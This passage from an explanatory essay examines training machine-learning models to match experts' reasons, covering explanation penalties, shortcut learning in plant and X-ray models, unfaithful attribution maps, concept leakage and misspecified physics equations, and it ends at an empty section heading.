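*L* = Σₙ Σₖ −*y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, where *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class for example *n* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class *k*. The last term keeps the model's weights, *θ*, small. The middle term is new, and it penalizes the model when its answer is sensitive to inputs that the expert considers irrelevant to that example. The expert marks these inputs with a 1 in the mask, *A*, and the rest with a 0. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if input *x*ₙⱼ changed slightly, and *λ*₁ sets the size of the penalty.

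Suppose every ill patient has both a lesion and a metal marker on the film, each coded as 1, and every healthy patient has neither, each coded as −1. One model adds 2 × lesion and 2 × marker, while another uses 4 × lesion alone. Both total 4 for ill patients and −4 for healthy ones, which the standard logistic formula converts to a 98% probability for the correct answer. The first term of the loss is therefore the same for both. The last term is slightly lower for the model that uses the marker, because 2² + 2² is less than 4². Only the middle term can favor the lesion-only model, and it does so only if the expert masks the marker, which adds about 3.7*λ*₁ per patient to the other model's loss and nothing to the lesion-only model's.

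Ross and colleagues considered rewarding sensitivity to relevant inputs instead. But small changes to a clear case should barely change a good model's answer, and nobody knows in advance how sensitive the model should be. They penalized sensitivity to the masked inputs rather than deleting them, because an expert's mask may be imprecise.

Checking accuracy on data held out from training, the usual way to choose a setting such as *λ*₁, doesn't work here if the held-out films have the same markers, because a model that uses the markers will do well on them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. The strength of the correction then depends on how much researchers trust the expert, since the data can't show whether she is right. In the test with gray squares on handwritten digits, masking the squares restored accuracy to the level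 of a network trained on ordinary digits.

### Correcting a plant-disease model

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried a version of this penalty in real research on sugar beet. They infected plants with a fungus that causes leaf spot, cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some people can't see. A network distinguished infected from healthy samples with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. That accuracy was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

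Attribution maps suggested that the network recognized infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar around infected leaves did reflect light differently. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason and masked everything except the leaf. After retraining, the maps highlighted the leaf, often its spots, and accuracy fell to 95%.

The agar carried information in all the test images, so the researchers made versions where it didn't by replacing the agar with a uniform value.

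| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Agar replaced with the average for the background | 81% | 87% |
| Agar replaced with the average for the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the second replacement, the original network did no better than guessing. The correction worked less well on ordinary color photographs, where no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely.

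The biologist could correct the network without knowing the right reason. Her mask covered the background and left the network free to use anything on the leaf. The corrected network could still recognize infected leaves that had no visible spots, and it relied mainly on wavelengths that an ordinary color camera does not record. Schramowski and colleagues say that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation would look like at such an early stage. The biologist had accepted only a region of the image, not a specific reason within it. To reject the agar, she needed to know little more than that sugar beet does not grow on it in fields.

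Tao and Shokri (2025) object in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that telling a network what to ignore does not teach it what to use. A network that can't use the agar may find another shortcut on the leaf, and nobody can list every bad reason in advance. They add that attribution maps can misrepresent what a network uses, and that the prediction error and the penalty may pull the network's weights in opposite directions. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues' method rarely beat ordinary training.

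Tao and Shokri's own method starts from a small region that an expert considers sufficient for the label. For two bird species that look different only in beak size, the region is the beak. Training alternates between fitting the labels and making the features the network extracts from the whole image resemble those from the marked region. To check whether networks had learned the intended rule, they trained them on 50 drawings of triangles pointing up or down and tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of similar triangles. Networks trained with their method got 83% right, compared with 71% for ordinary training and 60% for Ross and colleagues' penalty.

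The objection is good, but Tao and Shokri's remedy requires more knowledge from the expert. They say it is much easier to give the right reason than to list all the wrong ones. This is true of triangles and beaks, because somebody already knows the rule. For an infected leaf without spots, the biologist could rule out the agar but could not mark where the infection shows.

### Does agreement go with better predictions?

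If experts' reasons are good evidence about the right reasons, models that rely on the same parts of an image as experts should predict better under new conditions. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially believed this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks in several ways that use an expert's mask, then measured how well each network predicted under changed conditions and how closely its attribution maps matched the mask. To measure the match, they selected as many of the most influential pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area these pixels shared with the mask by the total area the two covered. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

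The first experiment used pictures containing one or two small crosses, and the task was to tell how many there were. In the training pictures, a box appeared in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. In the test pictures, the sides were reversed. An ordinary network relied on the box and scored 0, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Networks trained to ignore everything outside the crosses did much better, and their maps moved away from the box. Across all the training runs, overlap and score tended to rise together.

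They then built two tasks from real X-rays. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart on films from NIH and from a Spanish collection called PadChest. PadChest supplied 90% of the ill patients in the training data and 10% of those in the test data. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the film, where the two sources differed most noticeably. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and radiologists had drawn boxes around its signs. Here the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front. One direction accounted for 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other for 90% in the test.

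| Training method | Heart: score | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: score | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues invented, penalizes the difference between the network's internal state for the whole image and its state when the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. The adversarial method has a similar aim, but it trains a second network to detect whether the background is shuffled and trains the first network to prevent that detection. GradMask closely resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty.

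For pneumonia, the ordinary network scored 0.20, much worse than guessing, because it had learned to use the direction of the beam, and the test reversed the relation between direction and disease. ActDiff raised the score to 0.68, but its maps overlapped the radiologists' boxes no more than the ordinary network's did. Two other kinds of attribution map gave the same result. GradMask had the highest overlap but scored 0.49, so choosing a network by its maps would have meant picking one that did no better than guessing. In the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both score and overlap, but the networks trained on scrambled backgrounds had the highest average score and slightly less overlap than the ordinary ones.

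Viviano and colleagues also trained and tested networks on pneumonia data in which the direction of the beam did not correlate with the disease. The ordinary network scored 0.76 and ActDiff 0.60. Making the network depend on what the radiologists had marked therefore improved its score when the surroundings were misleading but lowered it when they were not. The lower score may be due to useful evidence outside the boxes, though ActDiff may also simply make training harder.

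The mismatch between scores and maps has several possible explanations. Networks may learn to detect a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A shortcut can also lie inside the mask. For example, the direction of the beam changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so drawing a box cannot remove that shortcut. The maps may also be unfaithful, in which case low overlap is little evidence of what the network uses.

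Viviano and colleagues tested only medical images, with small samples and large artificial shifts, and they say that showing no relation exists would take more work. They also suggest that methods that don't use masks might show a stronger relation. Still, the pneumonia results refute a simple rule linking performance to agreement with radiologists, because a network can improve greatly without looking at images more as a radiologist does, and can come to look at them more that way while still guessing.

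### Later evidence

In a much larger test of a related idea, Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a sensible-looking map indicates that a particular answer is correct. They trained two networks on NIH films and tested them on films from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, with 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this distinguished correct reports of disease from false alarms. The table gives one network's results, where 0.5 again means guessing.

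| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the map on the chest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| The network's own confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

For the other network, the map was nearly useless everywhere. Adding the map to a confidence-based warning system never improved it by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the system worse for the first network. At NIH, where the researchers had tuned the system, maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence, while in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. Much of the difference between the two sites came from which diseases the network reported at each.

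These results support Viviano and colleagues, though concentration on the chest is a crude measure of agreement because a map can lie entirely on the chest and still miss the lesion.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters. The larger networks' explanations did not reliably overlap more with experts' masks, and some networks predicted well with almost no overlap. Part of the reason may be that some of the targets are tiny. In the images of collapsed lungs, the marked area covered only 1.4% of the picture on average.

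Other studies point the other way. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes a method that aligns a network's maps with the relevant parts of a photograph. After training on one collection of everyday photographs, the network classified 96.6% of another collection correctly, compared with 91.9% for the best competing method, and it also did better in most other pairings. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also reports good results in new environments for a method that uses explanations in training. The paper suggests that the method's occasional failures occur when the maps are noisy, which can strengthen a spurious correlation, or when the features that cause a label differ between environments.

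Differences between the labels might explain some of this disagreement. People decide what counts as a dog, so the part of a photograph they would point to usually contains what makes the label correct. With pneumonia, the part they would point to may not contain it. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their methods. "From Attribution to Action" used regions that a second component had learned, not regions drawn by experts.

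### Which experts, and how far they agree

Judging a model's reasons by whether competent people agree with them requires a way to decide who is competent. If we choose experts by their qualifications, a model that predicted disease from foul smells would have passed the test in 1850, when many physicians believed that bad air caused disease. If we choose them by how often their predictions come true, their authority comes from those outcomes, and we have little reason to trust them on questions where they have no track record, which include most questions in new science.

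Experts also disagree with each other, sometimes widely. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten experienced AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, the researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, their preferences still agreed with those of researchers outside the discussion only 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about, though this figure is based on only 65 comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement on these at 77%. The best language model matched the chosen preference 60% of the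 time. Much of the rise in human agreement thus came from dropping cases the experts were unsure about.

Baig and colleagues also analyzed what the researchers said in their discussions to find out why they disagreed.

| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
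| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The top two rows show the difference between judgment as evidence and judgment as part of what makes an answer right. An experiment could show which researcher was right about the technique, but no experiment would settle how much novelty should count, so that answer depends on whose priorities we adopt. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the ten researchers may not represent their field.

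Radiologists agree more than this about where a disease appears on a film. In data that Chapagai and colleagues used, the point that radiologists marked as most representative of a finding fell inside the reference outline, drawn by other radiologists, 89% of the time. The peak of the better network's map did so 58% of the time.

Comparing models with a whole field instead of a small panel makes the test less dependent on a few people's preferences. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by language models with the papers that the same research communities published the following year, and finds that the models fall well short of the communities' taste. This kind of comparison still does not protect against an error that the whole field shares.

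### Plausible and faithful explanations

Experts judge a model's reason through an explanation, so their agreement is informative only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood how the model worked, they wouldn't need one. They judge whether the explanation is plausible instead. Comparing explanations with the correct answers doesn't solve the problem, since a faithful explanation of a mistake may have to seem unreasonable.

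Even an explanation that helps people may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A plausible explanation like this could be worse than none if a judge believed the highlights were the model's reasons for predicting that someone would reoffend.

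In an experiment by Schramowski and colleagues, 106 people watched a simulated program learn to classify tiny black-and-white images until it got every answer right. Some participants saw explanations that pointed to the wrong pixels, and they trusted the program less despite its perfect answers. The researchers had made up the explanations, so this trust depended entirely on how plausible the explanations seemed.

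Training can also make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied networks that identify three types of brain tumor on scans. One training method rewards a network for keeping its explanation map consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. With this method, the map's strongest point lay inside the tumor in 36% of scans, up from 27%.

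To test faithfulness, the researchers removed or restored parts of the scan in order of their supposed importance and measured how the network's confidence changed. One of these measures improved, another got worse and a third stayed the same. For pituitary tumors, both networks were over 94% accurate, although the map's strongest point lay inside the tumor in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier work had found that the type of tumor in this dataset can be predicted from the rest of the scan, so the maps could be correctly showing that the networks used a shortcut. If a map moved onto the tumor while the network kept using the shortcut, the experts would not see the problem.

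These tests of faithfulness can also mislead. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that removing even unimportant pieces of a scan may lower a network's confidence, because the altered scan looks unlike anything in its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simple enough to be useful can be perfectly faithful, and would prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

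The derivatives in Ross and colleagues' penalty accurately describe, by construction, how a network responds to changes in its input, but only very small ones. A network could incur no penalty because its answer stays the same when a metal marker becomes slightly brighter or darker, yet change its answer when the marker disappears. An expert who saw only the derivatives would wrongly conclude that the network ignored the marker, and someone would have to remove the marker to discover the mistake.

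## Forcing a model onto a mistaken human theory

Training a model to agree with experts makes its predictions worse if the experts' theory is wrong. A small example shows by how much. Suppose an outcome is the sum of its true cause, *t*, and some noise, *e*:

*y* = *t* + *e*

The variables *t* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nobody knows about *t*. The accepted theory includes only *h*, which also has a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.6 with *t*, and is uncorrelated with the noise *e*. For a painful joint, *t* might be all the damage that hurts, and *h* the damage that doctors have learned to look for.

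A model that can use *t* predicts *y* with an expected squared error of 1, all of it from noise. A model that can use only *h* does best by predicting 0.6*h*. This leaves 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the variance of *t* unexplained, so the error is 1.64. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 2.

More data would help researchers estimate the 0.6 more precisely, but it would not bring the error below 1.64, because *h* doesn't contain the missing information. The usual checks would not reveal the problem either, because the forced model's errors are uncorrelated with *h* and look like noise. Researchers who didn't know about *t* would conclude that the outcome is more random than it is. Whether they could discover their mistake depends on how the theory got into the model.

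### Expert answers as the target

The most direct way to force a model onto a mistaken theory is to train it to reproduce experts' answers. If experts label every patient with *h*, a model that copies *h* gets a perfect test score, although its expected squared error in predicting *y* is 1.8, or 1.64 if someone rescales its answers to 0.6*h*. A model that had found *t* would score worse, with an expected squared error of 0.8 against the labels. Nobody can notice the loss of accuracy without an independent check on the labels.

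In theoretical physics, experts can check an answer by redoing the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right. After the final runs, the researchers found that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use. Their grading key allows for the choices the models made, whereas a stricter key could have marked correct answers wrong.

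Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. The physicists found many flawed questions and errors in the answer keys. A model trained to match those keys would have learned the errors. In three sets of questions taken from public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the benchmark or its grading program for 148 of 152 apparent errors. One program marked a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) wrong because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the review, although the physicists also cut the number of questions from 202 to 116.

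On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions where the model had failed every attempt, so they would have missed any question where the model and the answer key shared a mistake. Most of the faults they found were slips or ambiguities rather than wrong theories, and the physicists could correct these because physicists agree on how to do the calculations.

### Knee pain

Nobody can calculate how much a knee should hurt. Doctors usually judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually deteriorates, by giving the knee's X-ray a Kellgren-Lawrence grade from 0 to 4. In *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, the economist and physician Ziad Obermeyer notes that the grade dates from 1957 and that the original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire, England, with no mention of their race or sex.

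In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade. Many researchers inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. That inference assumes that the grade captures every cause of pain inside the knee. The source of the pain matters for treatment, because surgery can help only with causes inside the knee.

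In 2021, Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues tested that assumption by training a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The pain score came from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee, and ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers developed the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295 patients.

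Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. The researchers then compared Black patients with other patients whose X-rays had the same grade, and with other patients for whom the network predicted the same pain.

| Gap in pain score | No adjustment | Same grade | Same network prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
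| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's prediction for 43%, 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). Both were weak predictors of individual patients' pain, with the network explaining 16% of the variation and the grade 10%.

The choice of measure could change who gets surgery. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient was in severe pain and the X-ray showed severe disease. When they judged severity by the network's prediction instead of the grade, keeping the total number of X-rays counted as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%.

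If the network detects damage that the grade misses, a network trained on grades would have missed it too. The second network could have matched the radiologists' grades perfectly, and its developers would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing damage.

### Diet from the same X-rays

Obermeyer reasons in his slides that if pain is predictable from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, presented the study as a definitive answer to whether the pain had other sources. Grote and Keeling were more cautious in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), pointing out that the researchers assumed causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation.

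In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed why this caution matters. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which the pain study also used. As Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains, the networks predicted surprisingly well whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Applying Obermeyer's inference to this result would lead to the false conclusion that a dislike of beans is in the knee.

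The diet networks relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Removing these cues made little difference, because the networks then learned others. Attribution maps might not have exposed the problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the bean predictions were only moderately accurate and came with spurious maps. The pain study's example map, which highlighted the joint, is therefore weak evidence that its network used the joint.

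The 43% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a network could recognize only a patient's race from the X-ray, and predicted the average pain for that group, patients with the same prediction would all be of the same race, so no racial gap would remain among them. The network would seem to explain the entire gap without detecting anything that causes pain.

Pierson and her colleagues anticipated several of these objections. Without controls, a one-point difference in the network's prediction corresponded to a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. The difference in pain was still 0.83 points after they controlled for race, income and education, so the network was not just detecting those. It was 0.77 points after they controlled for recruitment site, time of visit, and personal details including weight, smoking and drinking.

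They also trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. A network that relied only on peculiarities of particular sites should have failed this test.

Another result is directly relevant to the imaginary network. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network still accounted for about 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. This network could not have learned from its training data that Black patients reported more pain. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to the diversity of the data, which may have taught the networks to detect more kinds of damage. But the mixed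 data could also have taught them to associate signs of race with pain.

These checks make it likely that the network detects something real in the knee, but they don't show how much of the 43% comes from it. It would be useful to run the same checks on a diet network, because if that network also passed, passing would mean very little.

A better test would compare the two knees of one patient, which appear on the same X-ray. The patient's race, diet and stress are the same for both knees, and so are the hospital and the machine. If the network could reliably predict which knee hurt more, none of these factors could explain its success.

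A randomized trial would provide the most useful evidence for treatment decisions. Researchers could randomly offer knee replacements to some patients with severe pain and low grades. If the network detects painful damage that the grade misses, surgery should relieve more pain in patients whose knees the network rates as worse.

Another dataset supports the pain study's starting point, but not its conclusion. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 patients from the Emory health system into three groups. One group had much more pain than their X-rays would suggest, and 54% of that group were Black, compared with 29% and 31% of the other two. This confirms that mismatches between pain and grade are more common among Black patients, but the extra pain could still come from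 inside or outside the knee. A neural network assigned the grades, so they probably miss whatever the human grading system misses.

### Masks and penalties

Researchers can also train on the true outcome but penalize the model for using anything the theory excludes. In the example, we can write *t* as 0.6*h* + 0.8*g*, where *g* is the part of the cause that the theory leaves out. It has a variance of 1 and is independent of *h*. A model predicts 0.6*h* + *bg*, and training adds a penalty of *λb*² for each patient. The best choice is then *b* = 0.8/(1 + *λ*), and the expected squared error is

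1 + 0.64[*λ*/(1 + *λ*)]²

With no penalty, the error is 1. It rises to 1.16 when *λ* is 1 and 1.52 when *λ* is 9, and it approaches 1.64 as the penalty grows.

More data doesn't correct this, because the penalty grows with the number of patients just as the prediction error does. Ross and colleagues' penalty grows this way. If the total penalty were fixed at 100*b*², the error would be 1.16 with 100 patients and almost exactly 1 with 10,000, so the theory would serve as an initial guess that enough data could correct.

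A bad mask lowers accuracy, but a good mask also lowers accuracy on familiar data when it removes a shortcut, as it did for the sugar beet network. Researchers who trust their theory will probably take any fall in accuracy as a sign that the mask is working.

Testing in new environments can help distinguish the two cases. If the masked feature is a shortcut, the masked model should do better where the shortcut fails. If the feature is part of the true cause, the masked model should do worse nearly everywhere.

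### Lists of concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores an image for each concept on a fixed list, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and a second network computes the answer from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed these models under that name in 2020 and tried them on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The model had to predict the radiologists' grade, so both its concepts and its target came from the accepted theory.

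If the list includes *h* but nothing that corresponds to *g*, the error should be 1.64, and researchers could detect the lost accuracy by training an unrestricted model for comparison. But the model may also use information that the list leaves out. Suppose pain depends on whether the joint space has narrowed and on a second, unnamed sign. The list contains only narrowing, and its score can be any number from 0 to 1.

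| Joint narrowed | Unnamed sign | Score for narrowing | Predicted pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 70 |
| Yes | No | 0.91 | 40 |
| No | Yes | 0.09 | 50 |
| No | No | 0.01 | 20 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model identifies narrowing perfectly. But the second network uses the difference between 0.91 and 0.99 to detect the unnamed sign and add 30 points of pain. A radiologist would read that difference as slightly higher confidence. The model's explanation is therefore false, even though the model loses no accuracy.

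Researchers call this concept leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that the concept scores in such models contained information beyond the named concepts, and that natural countermeasures did not fully prevent this. In the example, rounding every score to 0 or 1 would block the leak, and accuracy would drop because the model had depended on it.

If the list is incomplete, a model either predicts less well than it could or gives explanations that are plausible but not faithful. The second outcome may be worse for science, because doctors would see a model that appears to predict pain very accurately from narrowing alone and would reasonably take this as support for a theory the model did not use.

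### Wrong equations

In physics and engineering, the theory imposed on a model is often an equation. A physics-informed neural network learns to satisfy an equation that its designers supply, and the training loss measures how far it is from doing so. If the equation is wrong, a low loss means only that the network closely satisfies an incorrect equation.

McShannon and Dietrich (2026) demonstrated this in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* by supplying wrong coefficients. One task was to find the flow of a fluid in a box with a sliding lid. In one version, coefficients that were wrong by 5% to 100% changed the solution by 26% to 71%. The training loss was between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct equation, so it did not indicate that the coefficients were wrong. Some of the difference in the solutions may be ordinary variation between training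 runs, which can be large at that stage of training.

They also propose a way to find out which coefficient a network has learned. Suppose the equation says that one quantity, *A*, equals a coefficient, *ν*, times another quantity, *B*. Researchers evaluate both at many points in the finished solution and calculate

*ν̂* = Σ*AB* / Σ*B*²

If *B* is 1, 2 and 3 at three points and *A* is 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, the estimate is 2.1/14 = 0.15. Anyone whose records give the coefficient as 0.10 then knows that something is wrong.

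On a standard equation for fluid flow, the method raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correctly trained networks and caught every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2% or more. But it compares the network only with the records. If scientists believe that the coefficient is 0.10, record that value and train the network with it, the method will confirm 0.10 whatever the true value is.

Errors were even harder to detect when the wrong value also shaped the network's design. McShannon and Dietrich could not detect errors of up to 2% in an equation whose rate also determined that design.

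Measurements of the real system can help researchers notice that a theory is mistaken. In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulated data together with right or wrong equations. The table gives the errors for Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid carried along by its own motion and smoothed out by viscosity. Each error is a percentage of the size of the true solution.

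| What the network learned from | Error |
|---|---|
| Data and the correct equation | 0.79% |
| Data alone | 2.07% |
| Data and an equation with a false extra term | 14.23% |
| Data and an equation without the carrying term | 7.98% |
| Data and an equation without viscosity | 6.64% |
| Data and a wrong equation, with a learned correction | 0.95% to 1.01% |

Training a model with a wrong equation gave errors three to seven times as large as training it with no equation. In another problem, about a chemical that spreads and reacts, the error was 0.36% with data alone and 161% with a wrong equation, which is worse than the 100% error from predicting zero everywhere.

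Researchers could detect failures this large by comparing the predictions with measurements they had set aside, or with those of a network trained on data alone. They should not rely on the network's own uncertainty estimates. *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026) reports that these estimates also became unreliable when the equation was wrong.

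The learned correction in the last row comes from a second network, which estimates what the equation leaves out. Zou, Meng and Karniadakis had earlier proposed a similar remedy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the correction restored most of the accuracy but was itself off by 19% to 25%, so it described the missing physics much less accurately than one might assume from the predictions.

### Audits, lemons and limes

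Experts can also apply their theory after training, by rejecting any model that uses features they don't recognize. An auditor who followed this rule would rightly reject the diet networks, but would probably reject the pain network too, because the features that radiologists routinely record explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions.

When an auditor wrongly rejects a model, we lose what it could have contributed, and we are unlikely to notice because we never see the correct predictions it would have made. To measure the losses from the rule, someone would have to keep running the rejected models in the background and compare their predictions with what happened.

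Audits based on a wrong theory can also approve things they should reject, as scurvy illustrates. From 1795, Britain's Royal Navy issued its sailors lemon juice, and scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and a common theory was that the acid in the juice prevented the disease. In the 1860s, the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. The acid theory gave no reason to object, because lime juice is about as acidic as lemon juice.

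In 1918, Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London tested the juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost useless. In terms of the example, acidity was *h* and vitamin C was *t*, and the navy had replaced lemon juice with lime juice, which matched it on *h*.

For a long time, hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages shorter and most sailors reached fresh food before they could develop scurvy. When the disease struck George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76, an official committee blamed him for not sending lime juice with the sledging parties. Lime juice continued to fail, and the wrong theory led people to doubt a cure that worked. Some doctors came to believe that tainted meat caused scurvy.

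### When a wrong theory still helps

Despite these risks, forcing a model onto a wrong theory sometimes improves its predictions, most obviously when there is little data. Suppose researchers have 20 measurements for each patient, and *t* is a weighted combination of them. A free model must estimate 20 weights, while a model forced to use *h* estimates only one. With ordinary least squares, the expected squared error on new patients is the error with unlimited data multiplied by (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1), where *n* is the number of patients and *p* the number of weights.

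| Patients | Free model | Forced model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.22 | 1.70 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.64 |

The forced model is better than the free model with up to 50 patients. If *h* had a correlation of 0.9 with *t*, the forced model would be better with up to about 120, so a roughly right theory remains useful with more patients. Methods that shrink the weights toward zero would help the free model and lower these numbers.

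But the forced model's better performance with little data does not show that the theory is right. With fewer than 40 patients, the forced model would outperform the free one even if *h* had no correlation with *t*, because it has less to estimate.

The other good argument for constraints is that they block shortcuts. The earlier infection example has the same form as this one, with exposure as *t*. A model forced to use *h* would ignore the blood test and have an error of 1.64 at every laboratory. The model that used both exposure and the test had an error of 3.5 when a laboratory reversed its scale, so the constrained model would do better there. It would do slightly worse if the test only stopped responding to the illness, because the other model's error was then 1.5.

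In that example, a third option is better than either model. Researchers who know only that the blood test is unreliable can exclude it, much as the biologist masked the agar, and let the model use everything else, including *t*. With enough data, the error is then 1 at every laboratory.

Restricting a model to what a doubtful theory allows is worthwhile if there are few data relative to the number of possible features, or if shortcuts are likely to reverse and nobody can identify them well enough to exclude them. Researchers still need a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the theory, or they won't know when the restriction has started to do harm. If the aim is to discover the mechanism, the restriction is usually a mistake, because a model that can use only *h* cannot reveal that something else matters.

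It is often possible to use a theory without being restricted to it. The pain network learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they record, as well as pain. Its training minimized

(error in pain)² + *λ* Σ (error in each radiologists' feature)²

This encouraged the network to detect what radiologists look for, but didn't stop it from using anything else. The researchers chose *λ* and the network's other settings by how well the network predicted pain in patients it had not trained on. If the radiologists' features had not improved these predictions, the search could have produced a *λ* close to zero.

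## Standards that do not need the mechanism

When nobody knows the mechanism and the experts' theory may be wrong, we could judge a model by standards other than whether its reason matches the mechanism. We could ask how often the model has been right in similar cases, whether anyone can check its conclusion independently, or whether it reached a new answer the same way it reached answers we already trust.

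### A record of being right

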